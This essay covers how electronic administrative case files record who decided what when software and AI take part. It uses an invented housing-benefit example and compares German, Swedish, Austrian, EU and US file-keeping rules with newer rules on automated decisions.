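# Tracing who decided what in electronic case files when software and AI take part

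## What a case file is for and what changes when it is electronic

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case, such as granting, cutting or refusing a benefit or permit. The case file is everything the authority keeps, in whatever form, to show how it handled and decided that case. A reader should be able to learn from it who made the decision, when, why and on what information. The file used to be a folder of paper, but now it is often a mixture of electronic documents, database entries and emails. Software now looks up facts, calculates amounts, drafts letters and, in some procedures, issues the decision itself.

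An invented example shows why it can be difficult to tell who decided what. An authority pays a housing benefit of 620 euros a month, minus 30% of any income above 1,500 euros. The tax register lists an income of 2,200 euros for one recipient. That is 700 euros over the threshold, so the benefit falls by 210 euros to 410. Caseworker A drafts the notice and team leader B approves it. But the 2,200 euros included a one-off bonus of 500 euros, which should not have counted. With the correct income of 1,700 euros, the benefit would be 560 euros, so the recipient now gets 150 euros a month too little.

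### Who needs the file

The first reader of a case file is the caseworker. In a training script for officials, the Bundesarchiv (2024), Germany's federal archive, explains that good files let a caseworker pick a matter up again after some months without digging through an old mailbox. They also let a colleague who steps in during an illness carry on almost without a break. Past files also show how the authority treated comparable cases.

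Team leader B, as A's superior, has to take responsibility for work that A did, so B needs to see what A relied on. The affected person needs to find out what there is to contest. A recipient who sees only "410 euros" can complain about the amount, while one who sees "income 2,200 euros, source: tax register" can point to the bonus. A court may read the file years later, when A and B have forgotten the case or left. An auditor wants to know whether the authority spent public money according to the rules. According to the Bundesarchiv, control by citizens, parliaments, courts and supervisory bodies depends on the state and development of a case being clear from the file at any time during the retention period. The rules of procedure of the German federal ministries impose the same requirement.

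The training script offers four questions for deciding what belongs in the file, since no general rule settles it. Does the information help to understand why the authority took up the matter? Does it show who took part, when and in what form? Does it show which options people considered? Does it show what they decided and why? Information that helps with any one of these belongs in the file. In the housing-benefit case, the register's report shows why the authority took up the matter, and the names and dates of A and B show who took part and when. The question about options is harder. If nobody thought of asking the recipient for a payslip, there is no option to write down, and a later reader cannot easily tell whether A rejected an alternative or it never came up.

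The idea that office work must leave a written record is old. In *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) listed the features of modern officialdom. Rules fix which office may do what. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and the people they govern can appeal from a lower office to a higher one. Office work rests on written files, which the office keeps in original or in draft. Supervision and appeal depend on these files, because a superior with a large staff, or an appeal body that never met the applicant, can check only work that has left a trace. Johann Herzberg (2018), in *Wird die Bedeutung der eAkte für die Digitalisierung der Verwaltung überschätzt?*, likewise reads Weber as saying that writing makes administrative action traceable and binding. Drafts matter because they show what one official proposed before another approved it, whereas the original shows what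 the authority sent out.

### Traceable, auditable, explainable, accountable

Weber's superior and his appeal body are both examples of what the public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls a forum. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's common use as general praise for good government. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

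In practice this has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what happened and, if something went wrong, usually has to give reasons. Then the forum questions the information or the conduct. Finally, it may judge. Scholars disagree about whether possible sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes them, because without them the actor merely hands over information, but prefers the word "consequences". This wording lets ombudsmen count as forums, although in many countries they have no formal power to punish. The consequences need not come from the forum. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

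Transparency alone does not meet this definition. An authority that published its benefit formula and every processing step would still not be accountable in Bovens's sense unless a particular forum could call it to explain itself. Forums do need the information, mostly after the fact, and the file can provide it. Three properties also matter here, and they are easy to confuse with accountability and with each other.

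Traceability means that a third party can follow a decision back to its inputs, steps, reasons and responsible persons. The Bundesarchiv's *Glossar zur Schriftgut- und Informationsverwaltung* (2026) distinguishes two senses of the German word, *Nachvollziehbarkeit*. It means transparency about what changes people made when applied to records, and an understandable account of processes, decisions and responsibilities when applied to administrative action. An authority can have one without the other. For example, its system might list every edit to the housing-benefit notice, down to the second, while no document explains why A took 2,200 euros to be the recipient's regular income.

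Auditability goes further, because it lets an outsider check the trace for completeness and correctness without relying on the authority's word. A court can follow a list of steps that the authority shows it, but it can't tell from the list alone whether the list is complete or whether anyone changed it last week. The nearest term in the Bundesarchiv glossary is *Revisionssicherheit*, which requires that records stay intact, complete, traceable, available, confidential and readable. An auditor also needs a way to test whether the records have these qualities.

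Explainability means that a person can give an understandable account of how a system got from its inputs to its output. The housing-benefit calculation is explainable, since anyone with a pocket calculator can follow it, but its result is still wrong. The explanation starts from 2,200 euros, and traceability is needed to follow that figure back to the register entry and the bonus included in it.

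### Inside an electronic file

An e-file system is the software in which an authority keeps its official electronic case files and routes them for approval. German systems keep the old paper hierarchy of file, case and document. In the example, the file might cover everything about one recipient. A case inside it might cover the change of income, and the documents in that case would include the register's report and the notice. A document can consist of several computer files, such as a letter and its attachments.

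A paper binder holds at most 600 sheets, as the Bundesarchiv training script notes, but an electronic file has practically no limit, so officials would find it very hard to sort out old material if the file were undivided. The case level divides it into cases that end when the matter is settled or a set period is over, so the authority can dispose of them one by one.

*Archivierung elektronischer Unterlagen der Verwaltung* (Andrea Hänger and Karl-Ernst Lupprian, 2005) describes the electronic file as a container of references to its cases, and each case as a container of references to its documents. The texts themselves, in all their versions, are found only at the document level. Metadata, meaning data about a document or step such as its author, date, version and status, are created at all three levels.

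A version is one state of a text. The system can save versions automatically, or the caseworker can save them manually. Together, the versions show how the text developed. If A first wrote "income to be verified" and deleted the remark before passing the notice on, an earlier version may still contain it. If versions are saved manually, the remark is kept only if A saved one before deleting it.

To circulate the draft, the sender then attaches an instruction, such as a request for approval, and the system places it in the recipient's work queue. The recipient carries out the step or declines it, and a note records what they did. Several people can receive the document one after another or at the same time, and it usually returns to the caseworker in the end. On paper, each person signed with initials and a date, and the colour of the pen showed the function in which they were acting. The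 German federal e-file system records the person, function and date automatically, according to the Bundesarchiv script.

These steps carry different degrees of responsibility. In the Bundesarchiv glossary, taking note is the weakest form of participation, although it still obliges the reader to point out obvious errors. An official who co-signs accepts responsibility for the part within their own remit. Final sign-off means taking overall responsibility for the decision or the wording of a letter, and each authority's internal rules and traditions determine who may do it. This last step is the approval, the act by which an authorised official makes a draft the authority's decision. A record that B clicked on something therefore doesn't establish who decided unless the file also shows which of these steps the click stood for.

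After the notice has gone out and nothing more is due, A closes the case. Closing ends the work on it and starts the retention period. Hänger and Lupprian say the system should then convert the documents into a format that stays readable for a long time and protect them from further change. If the recipient objects, the authority can reopen the case, add documents and close it again, which restarts the retention period.

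### Field values in place of documents

Much of the work on benefits or taxes takes place in specialist systems (in German *Fachverfahren*). Each processes one kind of case, often with its own database and log, and may exchange data with the e-file system or replace it. The basic unit of a specialist system is the field value. Where an e-file contains a memo on the recipient's income, the specialist system has an "income" field containing the number 2200.

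A document stays as its author finished it, with any later version kept beside it, whereas a database field usually holds only the current value. Hänger and Lupprian therefore concluded that a document must not merely link to a database record unless the system keeps a history. Someone has to copy the relevant value into the document or attach it, and accept the duplication. Suppose that the notice from March contains only a link, and the tax office corrects the recipient's income to 1,700 euros in June. A judge who follows the link in September finds an income of 1,700 euros next to a benefit of 410 euros. A and B now appear to have miscalculated the benefit, and the judge can no longer see the incorrect income figure behind the notice.

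Herzberg, who worked on IT strategy in Berlin's interior administration and was giving a personal opinion, would nevertheless move away from documents altogether. In Herzberg's view, the e-file copies nineteenth-century paperwork onto a screen. Citizens should instead enter their data in web forms, officials should work on the data in specialist or workflow systems, and the decision, its reasons and the offices involved should all be database entries. The authority would produce a written notice only on request, and there would no longer be an original. Herzberg holds that decisions would stay traceable, since people could view them online or download them as cryptographically secured certificates. That would give the recipient proof of the result. It would also preserve how the authority reached the result only if the system met Hänger and Lupprian's condition and kept a history of every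 value that mattered. Such a history is possible, but someone would have to build it and pay for it.

In most authorities, the trace will be spread across both kinds of system and beyond. An electronic artefact is any digital trace of work on a case, such as a document version, email, chat message, database entry, spreadsheet, log line or model output. Event logs are especially useful artefacts because they list the actions in a system in time order, with the account that performed each one. A log might show that A's account opened the case at 10:02 and B's account approved the notice at 10:40, but not what A or B was thinking.

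The case file includes more than the e-file system contains. The Bundesarchiv glossary distinguishes the file in the formal sense, the container with a reference number, from the file in the material sense, which is all relevant information on the same matter, wherever and in whatever form the authority stores it. Parts stored in different places must refer to one another. The income field in the specialist system belongs to the housing-benefit file in the material sense, even if a clerk who opens the e-file never sees it.

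### How much the software does

Software can take part in a decision to three degrees, which are enough to sort most cases. At the lowest degree, the system calculates or retrieves. In the example, it fetches the income figure of 2,200 euros from the tax register and calculates the figure of 410, and people do the rest. At the middle degree, the system recommends or drafts. It might propose cutting the benefit, flag the recipient for a closer check, or write the notice for A to read through. When an AI system has summarised, scored, drafted or recommended and a person then approves the result, this is an AI-assisted decision. At the highest degree, the system decides. When the new income figure arrives, the system recalculates the benefit and sends the notice. This is a fully automated decision, which the authority issues without anyone examining or approving the individual case.

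An authority can try to replay a fully automated decision, that is, run it again with its stored inputs and rule version to see whether the same result follows. It cannot do this with a team leader's decision, so more automation does not always leave a poorer trace. But a replay of the housing-benefit case with an income of 2,200 euros would return 410 euros every time, which would confirm the calculation without revealing the bonus.

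In the example, A wrote the draft and left the figure of 2,200 euros unchanged, and B made the notice the authority's decision. The formula correctly calculated 410 euros from the 2,200. The mistake lies in the judgement that 2,200 euros was this person's regular income. Possibly nobody made that judgement, but A or B may have, or the officials who once specified that the benefit system should use the register's figure unchanged.

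## What the law requires every file to show

Countries differ on whether the housing-benefit file must show who treated 2,200 euros as regular income. German courts and auditors expect a file to show who took part in a decision and what they knew at the time. Swedish law requires a record of the people involved, and Austrian law requires the approval of an authorised official. EU and US law put more weight on the reasons for a decision and the material behind it. These duties apply whether or not software took part, and automation is subject to additional rules.

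### Germany: a duty that follows from the constitution

No German statute sets out for all authorities what a case file must contain. Courts derive the duty to keep files from two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, as do the federal and state audit offices (Rechnungshöfe des Bundes und der Länder) in *Aktenführung und E-Akte* (2020). Article 20(3) binds the executive to law and justice, and Article 19(4) lets people go to court when a public authority violates their rights. Neither article mentions files, but a court can check whether an authority obeyed the law only if the authority can prove how it reached its decision.

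Two procedural rules make the duty matter in practice, and neither helps much if the file is incomplete. Section 99 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO) requires an authority to give its files to the court on request. Section 29 of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) lets the parties inspect them.

The most detailed account of what a file must show is *Anforderungen der Verwaltungsgerichtsbarkeit an die Führung elektronischer Verwaltungsakten* (2011). The presidents of the Federal Administrative Court and the higher administrative courts of the states commissioned this guidance from a working group, the Arbeitsgruppe „Elektronische Verwaltungsakte“. It does not bind authorities or judges, but it has had influence. The audit offices adopted its test of relevance in 2020, and Hesse used very similar wording in a binding ordinance in 2025. The guidance predates the federal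 E-Government Act of 2013, under which federal authorities should keep their files electronically. The Act did not lower the standard, since the audit offices read it as applying the principles for paper files equally to electronic ones.

The working group's first principle is completeness. The file must account for every relevant document, including metadata and processing notes. Parts such as the income field may stay in a specialist system, but the e-file must show clearly and permanently that they belong to the case, and a court must receive them with the rest of the file without having to ask. Data protection law restricts the storage of personal data to what is necessary, so an authority may not save everything "to be safe".

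Truthfulness also requires the file to reproduce, correctly and without distortion, everything that influenced the decision or may have done so. If caseworker A rings the employer, hears about the bonus, and notes only "income confirmed by telephone", the file records the call, but anyone who relies on the note will draw the wrong conclusion.

The third principle, comprehensibility, means that an outsider can follow the file without help from the people who worked on it. The working group wants authorities to disclose forms, templates, standard text blocks and input screens along with the stored data. An entry of "2200" in a field called "income" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the screen asked for one month's pay or an average over the year. Outsiders must also be able to open the file without the authority's own software.

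The fourth principle is permanence. Documents, metadata and information about each processing step must stay available and readable for the life of the file, even when the authority moves to a new system. The guidance also restricts deletion and later changes to protect this permanence.

The guidance requires the file to show which member of the authority had, or could have had, which information at what time, and how far that person took part. In the housing-benefit case, A had the register's report on screen. Team leader B could have opened it, but may have read only the draft notice. A file that contains the report and B's approval shows that B could have known what the report said, but not whether B did.

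The working group limits this requirement to what a properly kept paper file would document. On paper, B's dated initials on the register's report would have shown that B had received it. The electronic equivalent is a recorded acknowledgement, so the guidance does not require a log of every page B scrolled past.

### Choosing what is relevant

All four principles depend on what counts as relevant. The Arbeitsgruppe „Elektronische Verwaltungsakte“ says that officials, when in doubt, should keep anything that provides more than slight information about the facts, the authority's considerations or the result. This includes notes of conversations, minutes, margin comments and information on who took part. Whether intermediate versions of a document or informal consultations belong in the file depends on the case.

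Officials can apply the same idea day to day by using the Bundesarchiv's four questions about what belongs in the file, restated in *Aktenrelevanz* (2025). If B sends A the chat message "looks fine to me", it contains no information about income, but it shows that B took part before the formal approval, so A should put it on file. The Bundesarchiv also warns that the information needed for transparency may differ from what colleagues will want later. For example, a tip on which tax office answers the phone helps the next caseworker but doesn't explain the decision. Officials should keep both purposes in mind.

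Both tests let officials choose what to file, which is a weakness because the file is meant to let others check those officials' work. An official who never noticed that the bonus mattered will not think a message about it is relevant, and neither test would reveal the omission.

Data that the system records automatically depend less on this choice. The Rechnungshöfe des Bundes und der Länder say a file should include email headers, creation dates, routing information, signatures and co-signatures. They also want auditors to have read access to this information, and the audited office may not preselect what the auditors see. That comes close to auditability, since the auditors can look for gaps themselves.

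In Hesse, the *Hessische Aktenführungsverordnung* (2025), published in the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Hessen, the state's law gazette, has applied since 1 January 2026 and expires at the end of 2033. It requires a complete file to contain all relevant documents, "including all relevant metadata and log data". Because only relevant data is required, officials do not have to file every line of a log. The documents must prove who created, changed, co-signed and finally signed them, and third parties must be able to reconstruct the case. These provisions overlap heavily with the 2011 guidance, but they are legally binding on Hesse's state offices.

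The ordinance binds state offices and only recommends the same practice to municipalities and other bodies under state supervision. If a Hessian town ran the housing benefit, A and B would not breach the ordinance by leaving out log data, but the constitutional duty to keep a proper file would still apply. State offices may also keep relevant documents in a specialist system instead of the e-file, provided that system keeps them complete, readable and secure from creation to disposal. A benefits system that overwrites last month's income with this month's would be unlikely to meet this condition, because it loses the earlier figure.

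### Sweden and Austria: identifying the people

Swedish law has a short and concrete rule on who must appear. The Administrative Procedure Act, published as *Förvaltningslag* (2017) in Svensk författningssamling, the official law gazette, came into force on 1 July 2018. Section 31, as promulgated, requires for every written decision a document that shows

- the date of the decision,
- its content,
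- who made it,
- who acted as rapporteur, and
- who took part in the final handling without deciding.

The rapporteur is the official who prepares a case and presents it to the decision-maker. If the housing-benefit office worked this way, B would appear as the decision-maker and A as the rapporteur. A legal adviser who joined the last discussion but had no vote would come under the final item. Section 30 gives the adviser and A the right to have a dissenting opinion noted. When several officials decide jointly, any of them who notes no dissent counts as having supported the decision, so the list of names also records who supported it.

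Section 31 covers only the final handling of a case, so an official who entered the income figure weeks earlier and then had nothing more to do with the case does not have to be named. Section 27 partly fills this gap. When the authority receives information that could matter other than in a document, for example by telephone, an official must promptly record it, along with who made the record and when. If the recipient rang to mention the bonus, the file would have to contain such a record, but section 27 does not help if nobody rang.

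Under section 32 of the Act, a decision that affects someone's situation more than insignificantly must normally state which rules the authority applied and which circumstances were decisive. Section 10 gives a party the right to see all material added to the case, within the limits of secrecy law. Most of these provisions, including section 31, do not apply to municipal decisions that people can challenge through the legality review in the Local Government Act. Other statutes can also depart from the general rules. Section 28 allows automated decisions, and it is not obvious whom the record should list when no official took part.

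Austrian law concentrates on one act, the approval of a decision. Section 18 of the General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) distinguishes the original decision in the authority's file from the recipient's copy. The text as of December 2025, which dates from 2008 (JUSLINE, *§ 18 AVG Erledigungen*), requires an authorised official to approve every written decision with a signature. For an electronic decision, the authority can instead use a procedure that proves the approver's identity and the decision's authenticity.

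Without an approval, there is only a draft, not a decision, and even a flawless copy cannot repair the defect, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court. In another case, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) held that when an authority has a single head, as a district authority does, a decision counts as the authority's own only if the head or an official with general approval power approved it. If B had no such power, the notice cutting the benefit to 410 euros would have no legal effect, even if every figure in it were right.

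The recipient may still never learn B's name. Section 18(4) requires each copy to carry the name of the authority, the date of approval and the name of the approver. But it also provides that printouts of documents with an official electronic signature, which identifies the authority, need to meet "no further requirements". In cases since 2019, the court has read this to mean that such copies don't need the approver's name. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/7/2 Ra 2026/15/0087* (2026) records that the court confirmed this reading on 2 July 2026.

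The government considered the result sensible but hard to reconcile with the structure of the provision, and proposed changing the text. The Bundeskanzleramt's *Erläuterungen*, the Federal Chancellery's notes on the draft, explain that the electronic signature already shows which authority issued the decision and that the official's name serves no particular procedural purpose. They rely on a 1987 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that a decision need not identify the approving official as long as it is clear which authority is responsible. The copy of a court judgment, however, must identify the judge, because a party has a right to the judge designated by the allocation of cases.

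The government bill, the Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert werden*, therefore drops the approver's name from the general list and keeps it for copies with a handwritten signature. The National Council, the lower house, passed the amendment on 23 September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The Federal Council approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). Under the bill, the new wording takes effect at the end of the day it is promulgated, so anyone applying section 18 to a recent decision must check that date in the Federal Law Gazette. Ordinary decisions still require human approval, but the bill adds an exception for fully automated ones.

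Two further rulings make it harder to trace approval from outside. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2013) decided that an authority can grant approval power orally and that outsiders have no right to learn on what basis an official held it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) decided that a printout in the paper file without a note of an electronic signature does not show that approval is missing in the electronic file. A recipient who doubts that B approved the notice, or had the power to, therefore needs the electronic original. Even that may not settle whether B had the power if B's superior granted it orally and nobody wrote it down.

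### The EU and the United States: reasons and material

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since December 2009, sets out a right to good administration. Everyone has a right of access to their own file, subject to confidentiality and to professional and business secrecy, and the administration must give reasons for its decisions. The article applies only to the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union, so the recipient in the example could not rely on it directly against a national housing-benefit office.

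*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, cites the Court of Justice's requirement that the stated reasons disclose the institution's reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion". The Court treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was right in substance, so an EU body could lose a case over a decision whose result was correct. Article 41 does not require the decision to identify an official.

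In the United States, federal courts developed their doctrine by asking what they may consider when they review an agency's action. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges the action on the grounds the agency itself relied on, as shown in the record. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which concerned federal approval of a highway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court sent the case back for review on the full record that the Secretary of Transportation had before him when he made his decision. It would not accept statements drawn up for the lawsuit in place of that record. *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), which Brandes also discusses, confirmed that courts look at the administrative record already in existence. If the agency's explanation is too thin for review, the court should ask the agency for more.

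The Supreme Court relied on the rule on timing in a prominent 2020 case. The Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. Acting Secretary Duke gave the original explanation, and Secretary Nielsen added reasons nine months later. The Court's summary of the judgment, reproduced in Teaching Legal History's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), limits review to the grounds the agency invoked when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. To rely on new reasons, it must make a new decision. Midpage's case summary, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents*, reports that the Court cited a later *Chenery* ruling, from 1947, for this point.

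*Regents* concerned a policy, but the same limit applies when a federal agency decides an individual case. Suppose a federal agency paid the housing benefit and argued in court that it always counted bonuses as income. If neither the notice nor the record from March contained that reason, the court would disregard it. When someone wrote a reason down therefore matters as much as its content. But under the doctrine, it mostly doesn't matter which official in the agency had the reason in mind.

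### The duties as a checklist

The table lists the facts that a case file may have to show. The German column combines the non-binding 2011 guidance with the rules for Hesse's state offices. "Not required" means only that the provisions in this section don't require it, and other statutes may add duties. In Austria, for example, sections 58 and 60 of the AVG govern the reasons given for decisions, and section 17 governs access to the file.

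| Fact to be shown | Germany | Sweden | Austria | EU bodies | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Yes; binding in Hesse's state offices | Yes, section 31 | Yes, in the original; often not on the copy | Not required | Not required |
| Who else took part | Yes, and to what extent | Rapporteur and others in the final handling | Not required | Not required | Not required |
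| When | Time of each relevant step | Date of decision; date of notes on oral information | Date of approval | Not required | Reasons and material must date from the time of the decision |
| Material behind the decision | All relevant documents, metadata and log data | All material in the case open to the party | Essential content of official acts, where necessary | File open to the person concerned | Everything before the agency |
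| What each official knew | Yes, as far as a proper paper file would show it | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Reasons | The authority's considerations and evaluations | Rules applied and decisive circumstances | Not in section 18 | Clear statement of the reasoning | Grounds relied on at the time |

Suppose the housing-benefit file contains the register's report, the formula, A's draft and B's dated approval, and that the notice gives the income as 2,200 euros from the tax register. Under the German guidance, the file shows who drafted and who approved the notice, and when. It falls short if nothing indicates whether B received the register's report. It also has no record of anyone considering whether the income was regular. If A or B did consider this, a note is missing. If neither did, the file is accurate without one, and a note added in September to suggest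 otherwise would make it misleading.

In Sweden the file would probably pass, provided the notice also cited the rule on income. It identifies B and A in their roles, and the recipient can spot the bonus from the stated income. In Austria a reviewer would first check whether B approved the original and had the power to do so. The recipient's copy might carry only the authority's electronic signature. An EU body would have to explain the cut and let the recipient see the register's report, but it would not have to name A or B.

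If the recipient had sent the payslip to a US federal agency before the agency made its decision, the payslip would be part of the record, and the agency would have to justify ignoring it. If the recipient first produced it in court, the judge would normally not consider it.

None of these versions of the file shows which officials specified that the benefit system should use the register's figure unchanged. No rule in the table expressly requires an individual case file to name them, although their choice may explain the mistake. The German principle of comprehensibility comes closest to requiring it, because it covers the forms and input screens behind the data. An authority that wants a later reader to find those officials has to link the case file to the specification they approved.

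## What the law adds when software decides or assists

Suppose the housing-benefit system no longer needs caseworker A and team leader B. When the new income figure arrives, the system recalculates the benefit and overnight sends out a notice cutting it to 410 euros. The ordinary rules on case files still apply, but some of them refer to the official who drafted or approved the notice, and here there is no such official. An authority that plans such a system first has to find out whether the law allows software to decide at all. It then has to meet the duties to record, to inform the recipient and to name someone.

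Austria has just addressed these questions at length. The Nationalrat bill that removes the approver's name from electronically signed copies also adds section 18a, on fully automated written decisions, to the AVG. APA-OTS's account of the September vote reports no change to the bill, but an official who wants to rely on section 18a needs to check the Federal Law Gazette for the final wording and the starting date.

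### When software may decide alone

The approval that section 18 AVG requires must come from a human being, even when a machine produces thousands of decisions. The constitution doesn't require human approval. According to the Bundeskanzleramt's notes on the bill, the Constitutional Court's 1987 judgment accepted decisions without an official's name and held that a decision need not originate in a particular person's mind. It is enough that the authority named in the decision really caused it. Parliament could therefore drop human approval by ordinary statute, and section 18a(3) does so.

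Under the exception, software may decide a matter only if an ordinance names it and the matter is suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. The highest competent authority, usually a ministry, issues the ordinance. If it has not done so, the deciding authority may issue one itself. An earlier ministerial draft, also in the files of the Nationalrat, gave this power only to the highest authority. For suitable matters, the Bundeskanzleramt has in mind mass procedures that the law largely determines, where documents or entries in a form settle the outcome. A matter involving discretion may still be suitable if the administration can fix in advance how to use that discretion.

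In parliament, the government described a narrower use of software than the bill allows. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), State Secretary Alexander Pröll told the constitutional committee that only mass decisions such as uniform grant applications would qualify, not individual building permits. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence. The bill itself excludes decisions in legal-protection proceedings, and in administrative penal proceedings it lets software issue only penal orders and anonymous orders for minor offences. It also sets stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health data, but rules out no other field. *AVG-Novelle*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, therefore asks for a statutory ban in fields such as asylum and social assistance. As the bill stands, Pröll's limits will apply only if the ordinances keep to them.

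The housing-benefit formula would easily pass the suitability test. The whole decision might not, because the register's figure of 2,200 euros doesn't show whether the income is regular. The authority could settle that in advance with a rule, such as averaging twelve months of pay. Somebody would then have made the judgement once, for all recipients, and anyone tracing it would look in the rule's file.

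The bill's notes also distinguish automation from assistance. A decision is fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. If A types in the income and the system does the rest, the decision is still fully automated. Random checks don't change this. If the system writes a draft and B examines it thoroughly before confirming it, the ordinary approval rule applies. The notes don't cover the case in between, where B confirms a draft after a glance.

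If an authority issues notices automatically without an ordinance or special statute that allows it, the notices lack an approval and never become decisions. The same is true of a notice signed by an unauthorised official.

German federal law is stricter than Austrian law about what software may decide. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that Austria has neither limit, because an ordinance is enough and discretion is no absolute bar. Germany has separate rules for tax and social law. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which would govern a housing benefit, permits full automation unless something in the case calls for an official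 to handle it. A letter from the recipient about a bonus would be such a reason, but a bonus that nobody mentions would not.

Bavaria has departed from the federal approach. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the state parliament passed a modernisation act under which AI may also make discretionary decisions, in principle in every kind of procedure. The minister responsible named subsidies, procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as the first sensible uses. A bill of the Bayerischer Landtag, apparently the same reform, adds one sentence to the state's procedure act, permitting fully automatic procedures and the use of AI "subject to other provisions". The sentence does not require authorities to test or record anything, so any such duty would have to come from other rules.

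Finland chose a middle way in amendments that took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The decision must follow from processing rules that people drew up beforehand, which excludes systems that learn their own rules. In the example, an official could decide that the 2,200 euros were regular income and leave the remaining steps to the software. The file would then record a person's decision at the step where the mistake happened.

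Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board amended in June 2025, is an internal rule for federal departments, not a statute. It also covers systems that only support an official's decision. The department fills in an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide alone on the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision on the two higher ones.

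In the EU, national laws that permit automated decisions must comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. National law may allow such decisions if it contains suitable safeguards. Human involvement does not always take a case outside the article, although the wording suggests that it does. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided by the Court of Justice in December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated a score and a bank had refused a loan. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

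The case concerned private lending, but its reasoning also applies to an office where a system scores and a person signs. If an AI system recommends cutting a benefit and B almost always follows its recommendations, the recommendation may itself count as the decision under Article 22. An authority that wants to show otherwise needs evidence of what B did with the recommendations, and B's approval alone is weak evidence.

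### What "determining influence" means

Austria allows a fully automated decision only if technical and organisational measures ensure that the authority has a determining influence (*bestimmender Einfluss*) on the process. The phrase comes from the Constitutional Court's 1987 judgment. The Court wanted to prevent another body from producing decisions in an authority's name that the authority had not caused.

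According to the Bundeskanzleramt, the Court accepted two ways of tracing conventional software's output to the will of the authority in an earlier judgment, from 1980. An official could approve the printout, or the authority could approve the program, provided the program left the computer staff no decisions of their own to make. In 2006 the Supreme Administrative Court added that an outside contractor may enter the data and run the program on the authority's behalf.

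This reasoning works for the housing-benefit formula. Once the head of the authority has approved "620 euros minus 30% of income above 1,500 euros", the result for every possible income is fixed, so the head has in a sense decided each case beforehand. According to the notes, the argument does not easily apply to machine learning, where a particular result may be impossible to predict or retrace, and factors outside the law may influence it unnoticed.

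For such systems the bill relies on four minimum requirements, which apply to rule-based software too:

- sufficient technical traceability of the system,
- a documented test phase before use,
- the possibility of intervening in the process, and
- continuing checks that keep the decisions lawful and allow the authority to revoke faulty ones in time.

"Sufficient" traceability is a modest standard. The Bundeskanzleramt interprets it as having enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results, given the state of research on explaining machine learning, and being able to trace the training data. In its notes, it explains that a stricter standard would make machine learning practically unusable here. It also concludes that a system generally must not keep changing how it produces results while in use. If the law or the case law changes, the authority has to adapt and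 retest the system and have an official approve it again.

The group epicenter.works objects that none of this supplies a benchmark. The bill does not state what error rate would make a system fail its test phase, or what counts as traceability when nobody can fully explain a model's output. The group regards the four requirements as normal good practice for any government IT, which leaves open whether the authority really determines the outcome. That criticism is hard to answer from the text of the bill. A forecast also covers many cases at once, so an authority may know that its system gets 99 notices in 100 right and still be unable to say why one recipient received 410 euros.

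The ministerial draft in the files of the Nationalrat required that the authority be able to stop the process at any time and continue with a human. The bill refers only to the possibility of intervening because, according to the notes, every automated process reaches a point where nobody can reverse it.

### What the authority must record

Most of the Austrian requirements produce documents about the system, such as the ordinance, the test report and the approval. The bill does not list what the file on a single automated decision must include. The general rules on reasons and files still apply, but section 18a does not expressly require the authority to keep the income value, the version of the formula or the time of the register query with the notice.

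The bill sets much stricter requirements for chatbots. If someone files an application through one or receives legal guidance from it, section 16(3) requires the authority to store the entire exchange in a way that proves its authenticity. The stored data count as a note in the file, and the authority must immediately send them to the person or make them available online. The Bundeskanzleramt observes that this documents a chatbot's guidance better than an official's, which requires only a short note in the file, and only where necessary. According to APA-OTS, Elisabeth Kittl of the Greens objected that people's whole communication with the chatbot would end up in administrative files. If the recipient told a chatbot about the bonus, the file would therefore contain the full exchange, but it might still contain nothing about how the system then handled the information.

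The continuing checks also leave a limited record. Officials must examine random samples, and the share of cases they check depends on the subject. Suppose the authority sends 10,000 notices and 20 of them wrongly count a bonus. If officials check 100 notices at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 20 is only about 18%. Even then, the checker would need a payslip to notice the error. Sampling can therefore miss sporadic errors, as epicenter.works warns, and the authority that does the sampling also runs the system.

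Finnish law requires an authority to document the processing rules and quality checks before it uses an automated process, and to make a formal deployment decision. The Canadian directive requires departments to document the decisions of their systems as well as the systems themselves.

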